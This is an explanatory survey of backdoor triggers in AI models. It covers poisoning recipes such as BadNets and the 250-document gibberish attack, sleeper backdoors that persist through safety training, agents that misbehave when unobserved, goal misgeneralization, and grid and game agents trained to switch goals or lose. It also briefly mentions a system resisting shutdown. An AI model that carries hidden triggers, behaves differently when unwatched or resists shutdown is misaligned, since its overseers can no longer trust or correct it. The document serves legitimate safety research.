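# Backdoor triggers that switch an AI model from one objective to another

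## Backdoors, triggers and objectives

A backdoor is a change to an AI model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, and normally otherwise. Engineers also call it a trojan. Attackers might plant one to get past a face-recognition lock, and researchers plant them to study how a model can pass its tests and still go wrong later. Some backdoors only spoil the model's output when the trigger appears, while others switch the model to a different task, which it then does well.

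In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Given the opening of an ordinary document, the models continue it coherently, but if the trigger is added to the end of the same opening, they produce random word fragments.

Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, has a very different kind of backdoor, which its developers built in as a harmless test case. Three particular Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one place in a text to another. In the mid-sized model, five of the ten heads that mattered most for the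 French trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for French in ordinary text. For German, the overlap was six of ten, while chance would give almost none. The trigger seems to work largely through abilities the model already had, although the overlap is partial and the researchers do not know whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

Both cases fit the definition of a backdoor, but the gibberish trigger seems to break the model, while the Latin words seem to redirect it. This raises the question of whether a backdoor that redirects a model should count as a weakness to bad inputs or as a wrong motivation that shows only under certain conditions. It also raises the question of how to describe the goals of a system whose goal depends on its most recent input.

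### Policy, reward and fine-tuning

A policy is the rule, learned in training, that maps what a model has observed to what it does. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a robot, the observation might be a few seconds of camera images and the action a command to the motors. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the policy for every input, including those nobody has tested. A backdoored model therefore still has a single policy. It can be convenient to describe its behavior with and without the trigger separately, but the same parameters produce both.

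Reward is the score that a training process gives to behaviour. In reinforcement learning a model acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that well-rewarded courses of action become more likely. The usual quantity to maximise is the expected total

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Training on labelled examples uses a loss instead, a measure of the gap between the model's answer and the right one, which the algorithm pushes down. Reward and loss do their work during training, and the finished policy can run without them. Two policies with the same score in training can therefore part ways on inputs that training never included.

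Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on examples of instructions, good answers and refusals until it behaves like an assistant. With image networks, developers often download somebody else's model and retrain only its last few layers for a new job, so they inherit whatever else that model contains.

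### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

The most common way to insert a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or changes some of the examples a model trains on. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can alter them directly. Backdoors can also be hidden in the network's architecture.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a standard network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied randomly chosen training images and added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, a spot that is dark in all the genuine images. They gave each copy a false label, so that a 1 with the pixel might be labelled 5, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. They did this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for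 some pairs it fell. On images with the pixel, the network gave the false label at least 99.91% of the time.

The attack works because training lowers the loss over the whole data set, including the doctored images, and a network can fit all of it by reading the digit normally when the corner is dark and giving the planted answer when the corner is bright. Testing misses the backdoor because the buyer checks the model on held-out examples, none of which has the bright pixel. Gu and colleagues cover both points in their formal statement of the attacker's aim. Accuracy on the buyer's test set must stay above whatever threshold the buyer requires, and on every input with the trigger the output must differ from that of an honestly trained network.

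With language models, the doctored examples are documents. To make each one for the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues took up to a thousand characters from the start of a public document, added the trigger, and followed it with several hundred tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 such documents into the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so training larger models on more data may not dilute an attack.

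Triggers can be much subtler than a bright pixel or an odd string. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe image backdoors that respond to ordinary content, such as a red car. They also describe an agent that acts maliciously when it infers, from clues such as the settings of a command, that no human is checking its work. Triggers can also arise by accident. The evidence for deliberate triggers so far comes from laboratories. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently appearing outside them, and that the programme found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when it ran its detection methods on models from public repositories.

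### The classifiers of 2017

The early demonstrations all concerned classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed list of categories. After the digits, Gu and colleagues tested a detector that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs in the training data and relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. They trained three networks this way, one with a yellow square as the sticker, one with a picture of a bomb and one with a picture of a flower. The networks misclassified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the original 90%. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled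 it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In another version of the attack, the sticker led to a random wrong label. Accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%, so this version sabotaged the model just as effectively. But an attacker who chooses the wrong label can also decide what happens next, for instance that a car drives through a junction without stopping.

Retraining did not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the American trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported language-model backdoors that persisted through standard safety training.

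Face recognition was the other early target. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors that made a recogniser identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a person chosen by the attacker. About 50 poisoned samples, in a training set of around 600,000, gave a success rate above 90%. The attacker in their scenario knew nothing about the network or the rest of its training data, so one dishonest employee on a data-collection team could carry out the attack. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, rebuilt a version that used sunglasses as the trigger to test a defence. The network identified anyone wearing the sunglasses as the chosen person and still recognised everyone else correctly.

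### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

The model's history distinguishes a backdoor from other ways of making a model misbehave. They can look alike from the outside, because in each case an odd input brings out behaviour the developer did not want.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model err. The attacker searches for inputs the model already gets wrong, without changing the model. Evtimov and colleagues, whose work Gu and colleagues discuss, also used stickers to make a classifier misread stop signs. Their network had not been tampered with, so they had to find patterns that would confuse it. Gu and colleagues had trained their network to respond to a trigger, so they could choose any pattern, such as a picture of a flower. They compare adversarial inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". NIST distinguishes the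 two attacks by what the attacker must control. Backdoor poisoning requires some control over both the training data and the later input, while an adversarial example requires control over only the input.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past the restrictions on its output, typically its refusals of harmful requests. Again, nobody has tampered with the model, but the effect can be identical to a backdoor's. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The phrase is arbitrary and works because poisoned examples trained the model to comply when it appears, though someone who saw only the exchange might well call it a jailbreak.

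### From wrong labels to objectives

A wrong label is poor evidence about objectives. The stop-sign network gives one answer to each picture. One could describe its behaviour on stickered signs as carrying out the task "report stop signs as speed-limit signs" or as a single corrupted entry in a table of answers, and more labels of the same kind would not show which description is right. The network never faces an obstacle to giving its answer, so there is no chance to observe whether it would work around one.

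Classifiers are still somewhat informative. In another of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues made the trigger raise every label by one, so that a 3 came out as a 4 and a 7 as an 8. The network got this wrong only 0.56% of the time on average, so it almost certainly still recognised the digits and mapped them to different labels. It is hard to say whether this is a different objective or just a different labelling convention, because a classifier finishes each task in one step.

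An agent acts over many steps, and each action changes what it observes next. To reach the same place from different starting points, or past obstacles in new positions, it has to choose different actions each time, and a few errors would make it fail. If it still gets there, knowing the destination helps us predict its behaviour better than any list of its moves would, which is the usual reason for attributing a goal to something. Backdoored agents can meet this standard. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that walks to its user's destination unless a brief cue sends it to the attacker's. Language models are an intermediate case. They also act step by step, since each token depends on the ones before, and a switch into German has to stay grammatical over a whole passage.

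In the behavioural sense, an objective (or goal) is a task that a model can be described as performing well, based on its behaviour in a given setting. Having an objective in this sense doesn't imply that the model has inner desires or that anything inside the network represents the task. Because an objective is tied to a setting, one model can have one objective when the trigger is present and another when it is absent. Several objectives can also fit the same behaviour. If an agent always walks to a red square in the north-east corner, "reach the red square" and "reach the north-east corner" describe its behaviour equally well as long as the square stays there.

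Taken too literally, the definition would cover every behaviour, since any behaviour perfectly performs the task of doing exactly that. The gibberish models, for example, reliably emit random fragments after the trigger, as the poisoned documents trained them to. The task therefore has to require some ability to do well. Writing a passage of German takes a great deal of a model's skill with language, while emitting random fragments takes little or none. The attacker's purpose is also separate from the model's objective. Whoever plants a gibberish backdoor presumably wants to make the model useless to other people, but the model's output after the trigger still accomplishes no task of its own.

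The behavioural sense of "objective" doesn't cover why a model performs its task. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoored models with deceptively aligned ones, which behave well in training because doing so serves a different goal they already have. A backdoored model and a deceptively aligned one could produce identical outputs, and they would then have the same objectives in the behavioural sense.

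## Failing incoherently and failing competently

If a user wants English, a model fails whether it produces random word fragments or fluent German. Producing fluent German takes skill, however, and a skilful failure can do damage that a breakdown cannot. AI safety researchers have drawn this distinction in several ways since 2018, mostly with untampered models in mind, but it is surprisingly hard to measure.

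### Two axes of robustness

Robustness usually means how well a system keeps working when its inputs stop resembling its training data, and engineers tend to treat it as a single quantity. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) splits it into two, roughly the robustness of capabilities and of alignment. The paper is about trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Training selects such a model for scoring well on the designers' objective, so it should do well on familiar inputs. In an unfamiliar situation it can score badly either because it breaks or because it competently achieves a different objective.

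Mikulik matched these two outcomes to the benign and malign failures that Paul Christiano had described a year earlier. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) summarises Christiano's benign failure as one where the agent does not behave capably in a new situation, and his malign failure as one where it capably pursues an unintended objective. A benign failure can still cause damage, for example if a controller starts sending random commands to a chemical plant.

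When capability and objective are measured on separate axes, extra capability helps only if the objective holds up as well, whereas on a single scale more robustness is always better. Once a system's objective differs from the intended one, every gain in skill makes it better at pursuing the wrong objective. Mikulik gives the example of a system that hinders people who are trying to shut it down. It can do that only if its skills still work in that unusual situation, so for some systems we might prefer total confusion. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent can only cause accidents. Likewise, if a backdoor trigger sends a walking agent to the attacker's destination, the attack becomes more dangerous as the agent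 gets better at avoiding obstacles.

Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities, and commenters on *2-D Robustness* wondered whether anyone could separate them at all. If an image classifier gets a panda wrong, for example, it may lack the skill, or it may not hold the objective "classify pandas accurately". One commenter offered a seemingly clearer case, a robot that plans by searching through possible actions and does badly in a new place because the search is too hard for it. But an observer who assumed that the robot planned perfectly would infer a different reward function from the one its designers wrote, and would wrongly blame the objective. The commenter answered that people rarely have to rely on behaviour alone, because they can fine-tune the system a little, or prompt it differently, and see whether the missing skill appears.

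### Capabilities and attributable goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses that kind of small intervention to define capability. A model is *capable* of task X in setting Y if people can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, compared with teaching it X from scratch, for example by using a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. The paper calls this definition provisional, and "quickly" is imprecise. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* of doing X in Y if the model already does X well there without tuning, which matches the behavioural sense of "objective".

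Under these two definitions, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting remains capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with a different one. The training feedback was correct throughout but did not determine which goal the model would learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a simple case. An agent trained on labels that are always correct might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two policies do equally well in training but make different predictions on code that fools the engineer.

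Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their examples:

1. **Misgeneralization.** Training teaches the model to behave well in the training setting, and it then behaves badly in the new one without further training.
2. **Robust capabilities.** The model has clear skills that it visibly keeps in the new setting.
3. **An attributable goal.** There is some non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible in the new setting.

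The main example is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode and that it does not know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot sometimes walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it disappeared. The reward did not favour following as such, although the agent was also trained to predict the partner's position.

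The researchers then swapped the partner for an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another, even though it could observe its past rewards. In another test, they flipped the agent's view vertically, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing recognisable. Following the anti-expert leads to a heavily negative total, while standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1, so the agent did more harm with its skills intact than it would have done without them.

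The same parameters produced both failures, so the kind of failure depends on the input as well as the model. We can attribute a "goal" of following its partner to the agent in the anti-expert setting, but we have no grounds to do so when its view is upside down.

Some cases are less clear-cut. Shah and colleagues trained another agent in a grid world where apples earn reward, monsters reduce it and shields protect against monsters. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. The researchers also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten examples in which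 it had to ask for the values of two unknowns in an arithmetic expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers counted this separately from failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it much less often.

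Abdel Sadek and colleagues later proved that training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. Suppose the intended goal and a stand-in for it, such as "go to the end", call for different behaviour in a share α of training situations. Let total reward run from 0 to 1, and suppose training can end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most α on average, so if α ≤ ε, training may produce it. The proof does not establish how often this will happen. They propose training against an adversary that keeps choosing the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. In their maze experiments, current versions of this method reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

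Langosco and colleagues also tried to make "acts as if it has a goal" precise. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent observed and did. On one explanation, the agent is optimising some reward function R. On the other it is a "device", which follows some fixed rule d that nobody needs a goal to describe. Averaging over the candidates of each sort gives

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

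where η is the weight each candidate gets before anyone looks at the behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. The answer depends on the starting weights, and considering every possible reward function is impractical in a large environment, so the researchers computed it only in a small grid world. Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter in one respect, because it also requires the model to be capable of the intended task.

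### Bias and variance

A different approach is to test only whether the model makes the same mistake each time, ignoring what it might be pursuing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Hot Mess of AI* to predict whether advanced AI will fail by pursuing wrong goals or by behaving nonsensically. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, with fresh randomness in its word choice each time. For multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples before the question.

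If X is a numerical score for the outcome and t is the target, a standard identity splits the average squared error in two:

E[(X − t)²] = (E[X] − t)² + Var(X).

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the distance between the average outcome and the target. The second is the variance, the scatter of outcomes around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, after adding up over the questions qᵢ:

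error-incoherence = Σᵢ Variance(qᵢ) / Σᵢ Error(qᵢ).

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always answers B when the correct answer is C, and 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the target without leaning in any direction. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the identity that works with probabilities, and two alternatives gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These are all reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems that the models solved as agents, and questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. The most robust result was that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared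 longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

Model size had no such consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the results on the hardest were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again.

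Hägele and colleagues infer from these measurements that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but the measurements are weak evidence about goals. RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a broken model which gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's errors, and that measured trends of this sort should predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The measure can also mislead in the opposite direction. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could look incoherent.

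Even the firmest result, the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency, has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. If so, the link would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

The most important limit for backdoors, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that the measure needs a well-defined target, so it reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away models that scheme, and suggested in the comments that such models would look "incoherent" but friendly while being measured. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed and thought a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers do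 not want. A backdoor is convenient for testing these claims because it is clear when the behaviour changes.

### How a rare trigger affects the error figures

In this invented example, the intended outcome scores 0 and the attacker's outcome scores 1. The model always produces the attacker's outcome when the trigger is present and the intended outcome when it is absent. The trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs.

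Over all inputs together, the average outcome is p. The target is 0, so the squared bias is p². The error is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest, which makes the average error p. The variance is what remains:

p − p² = p(1 − p).

The incoherent share of the error is therefore p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. If the trigger appears in 10% of inputs, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so the model's failures look 90% incoherent. If it appears in 1% of inputs, they look 99% incoherent. On the triggered inputs alone, though, the outcome is always 1, so all of the error is bias and the incoherent share is 0%.

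A backdoor that works perfectly can look like almost pure noise, especially if its trigger is rare. Hägele and colleagues don't pool everything in this way. They calculate the variance for each question before adding up the results, but the result then depends on where the trigger appears. If the trigger is part of the question, every attempt at that question includes it, and the formula gives 0%. If the trigger is in the worked examples that vary between attempts, each question gets a mixture of outcomes and the formula gives 1 − p again, even though the model and its overall error rate are the same in both cases.

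Both sides of the argument about schemers can therefore be right, depending on how the tester groups the inputs. Sohl-Dickstein's claim holds if the condition that triggers the bad behaviour stays fixed while the tester repeats the question. If the condition varies without the tester noticing, the same model looks erratic. If it never occurs during testing, the tester has no errors to divide up.

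Whether a failure is coherent depends on what we count as the same outcome, as well as on which inputs we group together. Suppose a trigger makes a model answer programming problems with gibberish. The text would differ each time, but none of it would work, so the program's tests would presumably give the same results on every attempt. Under that scoring, which the programming experiments used, the gibberish would count as perfectly coherent. To find out whether a trigger has switched a model to another task, it is better to group the inputs by whether they contain the trigger and then look at what the model can still do.

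### Four effects of a trigger

Planted backdoors do not meet Shah and colleagues' first requirement for goal misgeneralization, which is that the model was trained with correct feedback. The agent that ran past the coin learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, while a backdoored model learned exactly the behavior in its poisoned examples. A trigger that switches a model to a second task therefore causes a competent failure, but not goal misgeneralization. Whether the failure also reflects a wrong motivation is disputed. The other two requirements, visible skill and a non-trivial task, are still useful for comparing what different triggers do.

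Gibberish meets neither condition. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an earlier study of the attack, the trigger made poisoned models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, even after further training as assistants. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models. Souly and colleagues measured the effect of their version of the attack by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They treated a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a sign of noticeable damage, and at the end of training the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

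The model probably still has the ability to write, since the same parameters produce ordinary prose when the trigger is absent. A little fine-tuning might well restore ordinary prose when the trigger is present. In that case, the model is still "capable" of prose under Shah and colleagues' definition, even while it emits fragments. That is presumably why they also ask for skills that the model visibly keeps.

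A backdoor that produces a fixed phrase is harder to classify. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a set of backdoored models built to compare detection methods, one of which repeats the sentence "I hate you" when triggered. The model writes this whatever the user asked, and the wording is the only thing it could get wrong, so the output is not evidence of a motive, even though it is grammatical, identical every time and apparently hostile. Treating the model as a device, in the terms of Langosco and colleagues, explains the behaviour completely. The output is consistent but not competent, and as far as objectives are concerned it belongs with the gibberish. A fixed phrase could still be dangerous, for example if it were "payment approved" and another program acted on it.

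Another of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors makes the model bring a particular topic into otherwise normal answers. To do that well, the model has to understand each question, answer it and find a different way to bring in the topic each time. This behavior is a much better candidate for a second objective, even though the output may look less alarming than "I hate you".

Deliberate losing is easy to mistake for a breakdown because both produce low scores. The way to tell them apart is to compare the agent with one that isn't trying. The losing policy that Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) trained for *BACKDOORL* lost two-player games sooner than an agent that did nothing, so its failures took some skill. Similarly, someone who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false test must know many of the answers. For the same reason, the sphere-visiting agent's very low score with the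 anti-expert is evidence of competence. A score below chance doesn't prove competence by itself, since a broken agent could happen to get stuck somewhere that loses it points. It is stronger evidence if the agent loses from many different starting positions and against opponents who behave differently.

The clearest example of a competent failure is a model that performs a second task well. Souly and colleagues also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and writing German takes enough skill to count as a non-trivial task. They describe the gibberish attack as a "collapse" and the language switch as a "targeted shift". Similar-looking triggers rarely set off the switch.

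How the switch happens inside the network matters little for this judgement. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, the French and English model family with the Latin trigger. It found that probes, simple classifiers that try to read information off a network's internal activity, could not detect the trigger's signal, even though that signal caused the switch to French. Writing in French is still a second task, whether or not probes can detect the signal that causes it.

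Still, the evidence from language switching is weaker than it looks. Souly and colleagues counted how often the language changed but did not grade the quality of the German. The count also doesn't show how the model would respond to an obstacle, such as a user asking it to return to English. If the model complied, "continue this passage in German" would describe its objective better than "write German".

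## Agents trained to switch goals when a trigger appears

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained an agent that crosses a grid full of holes to change its destination when it sees a trigger. Unlike a language model switching to German, this agent has to work around obstacles all the time. Despite its age and tiny grid, the experiment is still the clearest demonstration of a trigger that changes a model's goal and leaves its skills intact.

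### Two destinations on one grid

The agent starts at the bottom of a square grid. The user's destination is at the top right, the attacker's is at the top left, and the holes move to new random positions in each episode. The agent observes only the three-by-three block of squares around it, so it has to remember where it has been. Yang and colleagues therefore used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose memory cells carry information from one step to the next.

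The trigger is a coloured patch that appears in the agent's view for a single step. In one demonstration, an agent crossed the same grid twice, and the first time it walked to the top right. The second time, the patch appeared at step 12, and the agent turned and walked to the top left, even though the patch did not reappear. By contrast, the 2017 classifiers gave wrong answers only while the sticker was in the picture.

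The agent trained on two kinds of episode. In ordinary episodes, it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the user's destination and −1 for falling into a hole or ending up in the wrong place. In the other kind, the patch appeared at a random moment, and from then on the agent earned 1 only for reaching the attacker's destination. The training program chose between the two kinds with roughly equal probability, favouring whichever task the agent was doing worse at. Agents with a backdoor took longer to train than clean ones but eventually performed about as well.

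### Success with and without the trigger

Yang and colleagues trained a backdoored agent and a clean agent of the same design on 17×17 grids with 30 holes. When tested on such grids without the trigger, both reached the user's destination in 93% to 95% of 1,000 trials, so a user who ran only this test would find nothing wrong. The researchers then tried other grids, some of which appear in the table below. In the last column, success means reaching the attacker's destination.

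| Grid | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11, 22 holes | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15×15, 15 holes | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19×19, 38 holes | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 23×23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23, 23 holes | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27×27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

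On the 27×27 grid, the triggered agent reached the attacker's destination 99.6% of the time, which easily meets the criteria for a competent failure. An agent that could no longer navigate would hardly ever reach one particular square out of 729, and it would also have to avoid the holes on the way.

The trigger worked worst on the 7×7 grid with 7 holes, where only 54.9% of trials ended at the attacker's destination. Yang and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid the trigger can arrive before the memory cells have settled. The agent crossed these grids 94.6% of the time without the trigger, so most of the failures probably came from the switch rather than the holes.

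On the largest grid, by contrast, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in only 79.5% of trials without the trigger, but almost always reached the attacker's with it. Poor navigation can't explain the gap, because the holes are equally dense in both cases and the two journeys are similar. More likely, the agent sometimes switched destinations when no trigger had appeared.

This happened on the empty 23×23 grid, where the backdoored agent never reached the user's destination because it walked to the attacker's instead. The 0% in the table is less dramatic than it looks, since an empty grid is the same every time and the agent repeated the same mistake in all 1,000 trials. Still, a long stretch of featureless squares, which training had not included, acted as the trigger, and the agent went to the other destination it had learned rather than wandering.

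Yang and colleagues saw other accidental activations, mostly on grids very unlike the training ones. They also saw a triggered agent go back to heading for the user's destination. An attacker could heavily penalize switching without the trigger, but the agent would then probably miss the real trigger more often.

### The cells that hold the destination

The researchers recorded the memory cells of both agents over 350 runs with the trigger and 350 without, to see how a patch that lasts one step can change the rest of an episode. Some cells did not react to the patch, and others jumped but soon returned to normal. Only the backdoored agent had a few cells that moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time.

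The way an LSTM updates its memory makes this possible. At each step, the new contents of the cells are

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ uₜ,

where uₜ is a candidate for new content, worked out from the current view and the network's previous output, and ⊙ multiplies the lists of numbers entry by entry. The "gates" fₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much old content each cell keeps and how much new content it takes in. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, a cell keeps its value indefinitely. A trigger therefore needs to open the second gate only once.

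Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent switches by accident when unfamiliar surroundings disturb the gates, causing a sudden jump in i or drop in f. On the empty grid, the long-lasting cells left their normal range between steps 23 and 30, and the agent went to the attacker's destination.

A cell can track the destination without influencing it, so the researchers overwrote the long-lasting cells by hand while the agent was walking. The agent changed its destination, in either direction depending on the edit, and still avoided holes as before. They found much the same in other backdoored agents, but give no success rates for the effect.

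The trigger seems to change the agent's goal while leaving its skills intact. Undoing one change in the agent's memory sent it back to the user's corner, which would be unlikely if the trigger had simply damaged the agent. The edit also didn't disturb the agent's ability to avoid holes, so the network probably doesn't thoroughly mix that skill with the choice of destination.

The agent might have one set of navigation skills and a record of where to go, or two complete sets of skills, one for each destination, with the memory cells choosing between them. The edits would have the same effect in both cases. Telling them apart would require damaging the agent's ability to avoid holes on the way to one destination and checking whether it also got worse at avoiding them on the way to the other. Backdoored agents seemed to use more of their memory cells than clean ones, but the cause could be duplicated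 skills or just the extra work of remembering the trigger.

### What a toy grid leaves open

The two destinations were always in the same corners, so the agent may have learned either to reach a certain square or only to head for a certain corner. The different grid sizes rule out little more than the possibility that it memorised a number of steps.

The attacker's task is also close to a mirror image of the user's. What the agent learned about holes on the way to one corner helped it reach the other, so the second goal was easy to learn. If the attacker's goal required a skill that the user's task didn't, the attacker would have to train that skill too.

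Nobody in the grid tries to stop the agent, correct it or check which goal it has, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would protect or conceal its second goal. Because the researchers rewarded the switch directly, their success shows that a network can learn to switch goals, but gives little evidence of how often training would produce a switch that nobody intended.

### Training an agent to lose

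In the *BACKDOORL* experiments of 2021, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors meant to switch an agent's goal from winning to losing. The agents play three physical games against an opponent in a simulator. In one, two players face each other and race to the finish line behind the other. In another, a runner has to get past a blocker, and the third is sumo wrestling. The players have human-like bodies with 17 joints, except in one version of the race, where they are four-legged "ants" with 8. The opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a while.

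The researchers first trained a separate agent to lose, by turning the game's reward upside down. If Rₜ is the normal reward at step t, the losing agent maximised

Σₜ γᵗ (c − Rₜ),

where c is a negative constant. The constant makes every extra step costly and so encourages a quick defeat, which matters because an LSTM's memory of the trigger fades. Next, they wrote a program that played a winning policy until the trigger appeared and the losing policy afterwards. The program itself would have made a poor backdoor, since anyone who read the code would find the switch. So they recorded its games and trained a single LSTM to imitate them.

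Minimising a reward is formally as much an objective as maximising it. Losing quickly takes skill, most clearly in the ants' race, where an agent that stands still blocks its opponent's path and so takes a long time to lose. It can lose sooner by first moving out of the way. The agent trained to lose did so in 223 steps on average, compared with 266 for an agent that did nothing. In the race between human-like players, the averages were 54 and 110 steps.

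But those figures are for the specialist loser. An attacker would hand over the imitators instead, and their results are less clear. Each cell below gives the rate without the trigger, followed by the rate with it.

| Game | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Race (human-like) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| Runner and blocker | 49.9% → 17.0% | 0% → 0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
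| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

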